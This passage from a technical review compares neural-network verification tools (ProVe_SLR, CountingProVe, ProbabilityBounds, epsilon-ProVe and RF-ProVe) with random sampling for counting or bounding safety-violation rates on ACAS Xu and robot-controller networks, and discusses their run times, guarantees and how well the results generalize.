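ProVe_SLR took longer than the original CountingProVe on all seven networks, from 1.6 times as long on the third robot network to 5.2 times as long on ACAS Xu 4.9. It took 4 to 13 times as long as CountingProVe_SLR, so CountingProVe_SLR is the better choice for anyone who only needs a lower bound.

A lower bound proves that a network is at least this unsafe, but a safety engineer would also want an upper bound on how unsafe it might be. To get one, CountingProVe needs a second run that counts the safe inputs, and the workshop paper reports no such run.

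A second run would probably take about as long as the first. In the IJCAI paper, CountingProVe needed 241 to 247 minutes to compute both ends of the interval for these three ACAS Xu networks, roughly twice the time that the lower bound alone took in the workshop paper. (The earlier PC was also slower, so the comparison is rough.) Doubling CountingProVe's times in the benchmark changes the picture for the robot networks:

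| Network | ProVe_SLR, exact rate | CountingProVe, both bounds (estimate) | CountingProVe_SLR, both bounds (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 1 | 3 h 46 min | 4 h 34 min | 1 h 24 min |
| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 2 | 4 h 20 min | 5 h 2 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 3 | 3 h 12 min | 4 h 4 min | 1 h 34 min |
| Robot, 13 inputs | 5 h 41 min | 6 h 42 min | 3 h |

By these estimates, ProVe_SLR computes a robot network's exact rate in less time than the original CountingProVe needs to compute an interval around it. This is a stronger result for exact counting than either of the paper's headline percentages, but it depends on the guess that both runs take equally long. CountingProVe_SLR would still be about two to three times as fast as ProVe_SLR on these networks. On ACAS Xu, the extra hours spent computing an exact rate add much more information because the upper bounds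 were so loose.

### Two techniques, one comparison

The plain exact counter lacks both of ProVe_SLR's techniques, SLR and parallel checking, so the benchmark can't show how much each contributes. A proper test would add a counter with only SLR and another with only parallel checking. The original ProVe already had parallel checking without SLR. Running it on the same seven networks would have shown what SLR adds to exact counting, but the table doesn't include it.

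Marzari and colleagues attribute part of the gain to fewer splits, but they give no counts for any of the programs. Reporting the number of boxes would have helped separate the effect of SLR from that of the GPU, even without extra runs, because SLR reduces that number and a GPU does not. Marzari's 2026 thesis reprints the table and the percentages unchanged, without a test that separates the two techniques.

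The comparison between the two versions of CountingProVe comes closer to isolating the effect of SLR. If CountingProVe called the GPU-based ProVe in the workshop runs, as it had in the IJCAI paper, then both versions counted in parallel and the 2.2 to 3.3 times speedup comes mostly from SLR. The rewritten GPU code could also account for some of it.

SLR's effect on a full count with ProVe_SLR could be larger or smaller than this speedup, because CountingProVe calls its exact counter only on small boxes, where fewer ReLUs are undecided than in the full region. CountingProVe also spends much of its time on sampling, which SLR does not affect.

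### How far the results generalize

All seven networks are tiny. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 weights and biases, and the nine-input robot networks have fewer than 500 each. The 13-input network, meant to test scaling, has about 5,400. ACAS Xu remains a standard benchmark for yes/no verifiers, but they are now also tested on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Some of the properties to be verified for this classifier let all 150,528 pixel values vary.

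For a counter, the number of inputs matters more than the number of weights, but the benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of adding inputs. ProVe_SLR took only about 1.5 times as long with 13 inputs as on average with nine, but the 13-input network also has wider layers and more actions, and the paper doesn't give the intervals in that network's property. If they confine most of the lidar readings as tightly as in the nine-input case, the extra inputs would add little work.

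A better test would keep the same network and property and widen the intervals one input at a time until ProVe_SLR ran out of time. It never ran out of time in the published results, so they don't show its limit.

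## Sampling and certified bounds as alternatives to an exact count

ProVe_SLR is worth its hours of computing only if no faster method would suffice. The simplest alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which involves drawing random inputs from the permitted region, running the network on each, and reporting the share that violate the property. In the workshop paper, Marzari and colleagues accept that sampling is orders of magnitude faster and reasonably accurate, but object that it can miss very rare violations, which matter when a robot's mistakes could injure people or wreck expensive hardware.

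### Rare violations

The test network had three inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of 32 nodes, and a single output that the property requires to be positive. One million random samples contained no violations, giving an estimated violation rate of 0%, but ProVe_SLR found a rate of 0.00012%.

A miss was quite likely with that many samples. A rate of 0.00012% is 1.2 in a million, so a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and the chance that they contain none is

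$$(1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30.$$

With ten million samples, the chance of a miss would have been about 1 in 160,000. The extra samples would have taken very little time. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, a paper for the 2024 AAAI conference, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) report that a million samples took 0.6 seconds on an ACAS Xu network about ten times as large as the three-input one.

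The estimate of zero was wrong, and the main mistake was to report it without a margin of error. If the true rate is p, then N samples all miss with a probability of about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, which is 0.0003% for a million samples. The test therefore supported an upper limit of 0.0003% with 95% confidence, and the true rate was below that limit.

Marzari and colleagues conclude that safety work needs better approximations, such as CountingProVe_SLR, but they don't report running it on this network. It might well have returned zero too. CountingProVe uses samples to decide where to cut. The 1.5 million samples it drew in some of the earlier experiments would contain about two of these violations on average, and about one such set in six would contain none. With no violations to guide the cut, a coin toss can easily leave a box that contains none, which makes that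 repetition's estimate zero. Because the program returns the smallest of its 350 estimates, a single zero makes the whole lower bound zero, which is valid but useless.

Sampling works very well at higher violation rates. For ACAS Xu 4.3, which has a violation rate of 1.43%, a million samples give a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. This margin depends on the violation rate and the number of samples but not on the number of network inputs, so sampling avoids the exponential growth that slows exact counters. A few seconds of sampling would rank the benchmark's three ACAS Xu networks with near certainty, while ProVe_SLR took hours for each.

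Sampling can't prove that there are no violations, however long it runs. Three billion samples without a violation would put the violation rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence, and would take about half an hour at the speed above. A smaller unsafe region could still exist, which a yes/no verifier can rule out. Exact counting is therefore most useful when a network violates the property and someone needs to know the rate with certainty.

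### Certain bounds that tighten over time

Boetius and colleagues' program, ProbabilityBounds, computes lower and upper bounds on the violation rate that are guaranteed to hold whenever the user stops it. It searches a tree of boxes much as ProVe_SLR does. The total volume it has proved unsafe gives the lower bound, and the total volume it has proved safe gives the upper bound. The bounds tighten as the program proves more boxes safe or unsafe.

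ProbabilityBounds is also more selective than ProVe_SLR about which boxes it checks and where it cuts them. It takes the largest undecided boxes first, because settling them closes the gap between the bounds fastest. Before cutting a box, it uses fast interval arithmetic to estimate the effect of a cut along each input, then chooses the most promising one. It also treats the violation condition as part of the network, so its linear bounds, which come from CROWN, avoid the looseness of comparing separate score ranges.

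Boetius and colleagues ran it on the three ACAS Xu networks from the workshop paper:

| ACAS Xu network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min |
| 4.9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |

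The times for ProVe_SLR come from the workshop paper and were measured on a more powerful computer, which favors ProVe_SLR in the comparison. That PC had a 14-core processor from 2022 and a GPU. Boetius and colleagues deliberately used a weaker PC with a four-core processor from 2013 and no GPU.

After one minute, the interval for 4.3 still overlaps the other two. The one-minute intervals are about 1.6 percentage points wide, narrower than the ones CountingProVe took about four hours to compute for these networks. Those were 2.3 to 2.7 points wide and held only with high probability. After an hour, the three intervals no longer overlap, so they prove the same ranking as the exact rates. This took three hours of computing in total, compared with almost 26 for ProVe_SLR.

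Bounds still give less information than an exact count. After an hour, the interval for network 4.3 is 0.63 percentage points wide, almost half of the rate, and could not distinguish it from another network with a rate of 1.5%.

Longer runs help only slowly. With five inputs, halving the width of the boxes along the border takes about 16 times as many of them, so 60 times as much computing should narrow the interval by a factor of about 60^(1/4), or 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the intervals for 4.3 and 5.8 both narrowed by a factor of 2.6. (The interval for 4.9 did better, narrowing by a factor of 7.)

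The same calculation raises doubt about whether ProVe_SLR's rates are exact. Narrowing the interval for 4.3 to 0.01 points, to match the two decimal places of ProVe_SLR's figure, would take about 16 million hours on the 2013 PC. ProVe_SLR would have to be almost two million times as fast to settle as much of the region in under nine hours. Its GPU makes it much faster, but probably not by that much, which suggests that ProVe_SLR, like ProVe, stopped at a smallest box size and left some boxes along the border undecided.

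ProbabilityBounds doesn't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but Boetius and colleagues say it could be extended to do so.

### Inputs that are not equally likely

ProbabilityBounds can also weight inputs by how likely they are, unlike the violation rate. It adds up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their volumes, and it works with any distribution for which a program can compute those probabilities exactly.

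The choice of input distribution can change the result. In one test, Boetius and colleagues checked the fairness of a small network that predicts whether a person has a high salary from age, education and capital gains. To pass, the network had to predict a high salary for the disadvantaged sex at least 85% as often as for the other. It passed under a distribution that gave some weight to impossible inputs, such as negative ages, but failed when the researchers limited the same distribution to realistic values.

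The number of inputs remains the main obstacle. On a fairness benchmark built from US census data, the full verification program, which uses ProbabilityBounds for each probability, solved cases with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but reached its one-hour limit with eight. Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, a layer of 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time. This is limited evidence of scaling, because the larger networks predicted incomes no better than the small ones and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

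### Why counters don't split on neurons

Leading yes/no verifiers split on neurons rather than inputs, which makes them less dependent on the number of inputs. α-β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place in the 2026 verification competition, combines this search with bounds computed on a GPU. It picks an undecided ReLU and treats two cases separately, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer adds any error to the bounds. In a network with hundreds of inputs, a few well-chosen neuron splits can tighten the bounds more than a huge number of splits on single inputs.

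Neuron splits can also follow a slanted border, which box splits cannot do. In the earlier example, where the network outputs x₁ − x₂, repeatedly halving boxes always leaves some undecided along the diagonal of the square. But if a hidden ReLU receives x₁ − x₂ as its input, a single split on that ReLU cuts the square into two triangles, one entirely safe and the other entirely unsafe.

A counter must then compute the volume of each piece. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, but each neuron split adds a slanted face, and after many splits the region is an irregular solid with as many dimensions as the network has inputs. Computing the exact volume of such a solid in many dimensions is in general #P-hard, as is the original counting problem. A yes/no verifier doesn't need the volume, because it only has to show that no piece contains a violation.

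Boetius and colleagues call neuron splitting a promising direction for future work, but a challenging one for this reason. A program could estimate the volumes by sampling, but its bounds would no longer be certain.

### ε-ProVe

Marzari's own later methods give up certainty. The first, ε-ProVe, also has a different aim, which is to list the safe regions as well as measure them, so that a developer could retrain the network on the rest.

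ε-ProVe searches the same kind of tree as ProVe_SLR but replaces the guaranteed output bounds with samples. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box and takes the smallest and largest outputs as the box's range. If all the samples are safe, it accepts the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box, down to a smallest size.

The guarantee uses the same reasoning as the confidence limit above. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 samples would all be safe is less than

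$$0.995^{3500} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}.$$

Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of making this mistake at least once is below 0.1%, so Marzari and colleagues can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every box on the safe list is safe.

Rare violations can fall within the remaining 0.5%. On the three-input network from the workshop paper, 3,500 samples would all be safe 99.6% of the time. In those cases, ε-ProVe would stop at the first box and report the whole region as safe, which is the error the workshop paper warned about. The guarantee would still be correct, since far less than 0.5% of the region is unsafe.

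Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on their own PC and used it to compute an upper limit on the violation rate:

| ACAS Xu network | ε-ProVe (99.9% confidence) | ProbabilityBounds after 10 s (certain) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 3.61% in 65 s | 2.92% |
| 4.9 | 0.73% in 20 s | 3.31% |
| 5.8 | 4.52% in 57 s | 4.13% |

ProbabilityBounds computed the tighter limit on two of the three networks, in less time and with certainty. But an appendix to the same paper lists ε-ProVe's result for network 4.3 as 2.43% in 41 seconds, which would reverse the order for that network. In the wider comparison, ProbabilityBounds was both faster and tighter on 13 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks. ε-ProVe was therefore often the better choice for a quick limit, for users who accept its weaker guarantee.

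Plain sampling is even better if only the rate matters. On ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe took 26.9 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the region, while a million random samples gave a safe share of 99.25% in 0.6 seconds. ε-ProVe takes longer, but it also locates the safe regions. It can also handle more inputs than the workshop paper tried. On a robot controller with 22 inputs, it took about a minute and found 64.7% of the region to be safe, compared with 67.6% by sampling.

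### RF-ProVe

A list of thousands of boxes is hard to use. To shorten it, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) developed RF-ProVe, a program they describe in their paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe first labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether the network's output meets a chosen condition. It then uses them to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each divide the input region into boxes in a different way. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which all the labeled inputs meet the condition, tests them with further random samples, and discards any box where a sample fails.

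With the published settings, a box needs about 1,380 successful samples to establish with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of it is wrong. The pseudocode sets this number for each box separately, so the confidence that every box on a long list meets the 0.5% limit is lower.

The hardest test was Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task. The goal was to cover 90% of the inputs that lead to a given pair of actions. Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which returns only regions that it has proved correct:

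| Method | Regions | Share covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the goal, and ε-ProVe had memory problems. Marzari and colleagues also tested an exact method from 2020, but only on a set of small aircraft networks, because it could not scale to the larger networks in the control tasks. On the aircraft networks, the exact method took 6,352 seconds on average, while RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of the target region in 0.3 seconds. They didn't test ProVe_SLR.

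RF-ProVe does not replace a counter. Its boxes can overlap, so adding up their volumes does not give a rate, and it estimates its coverage by random sampling. Someone who wants only the violation rate could use the samples directly.

Marzari's public toolkit, *ProbVerNet*, brings this later work together. It lists four methods with probabilistic guarantees: ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe, CountingProVe and PT-LiRPA, a yes/no verifier that uses samples to tighten LiRPA bounds. It does not list ProVe or ProVe_SLR.
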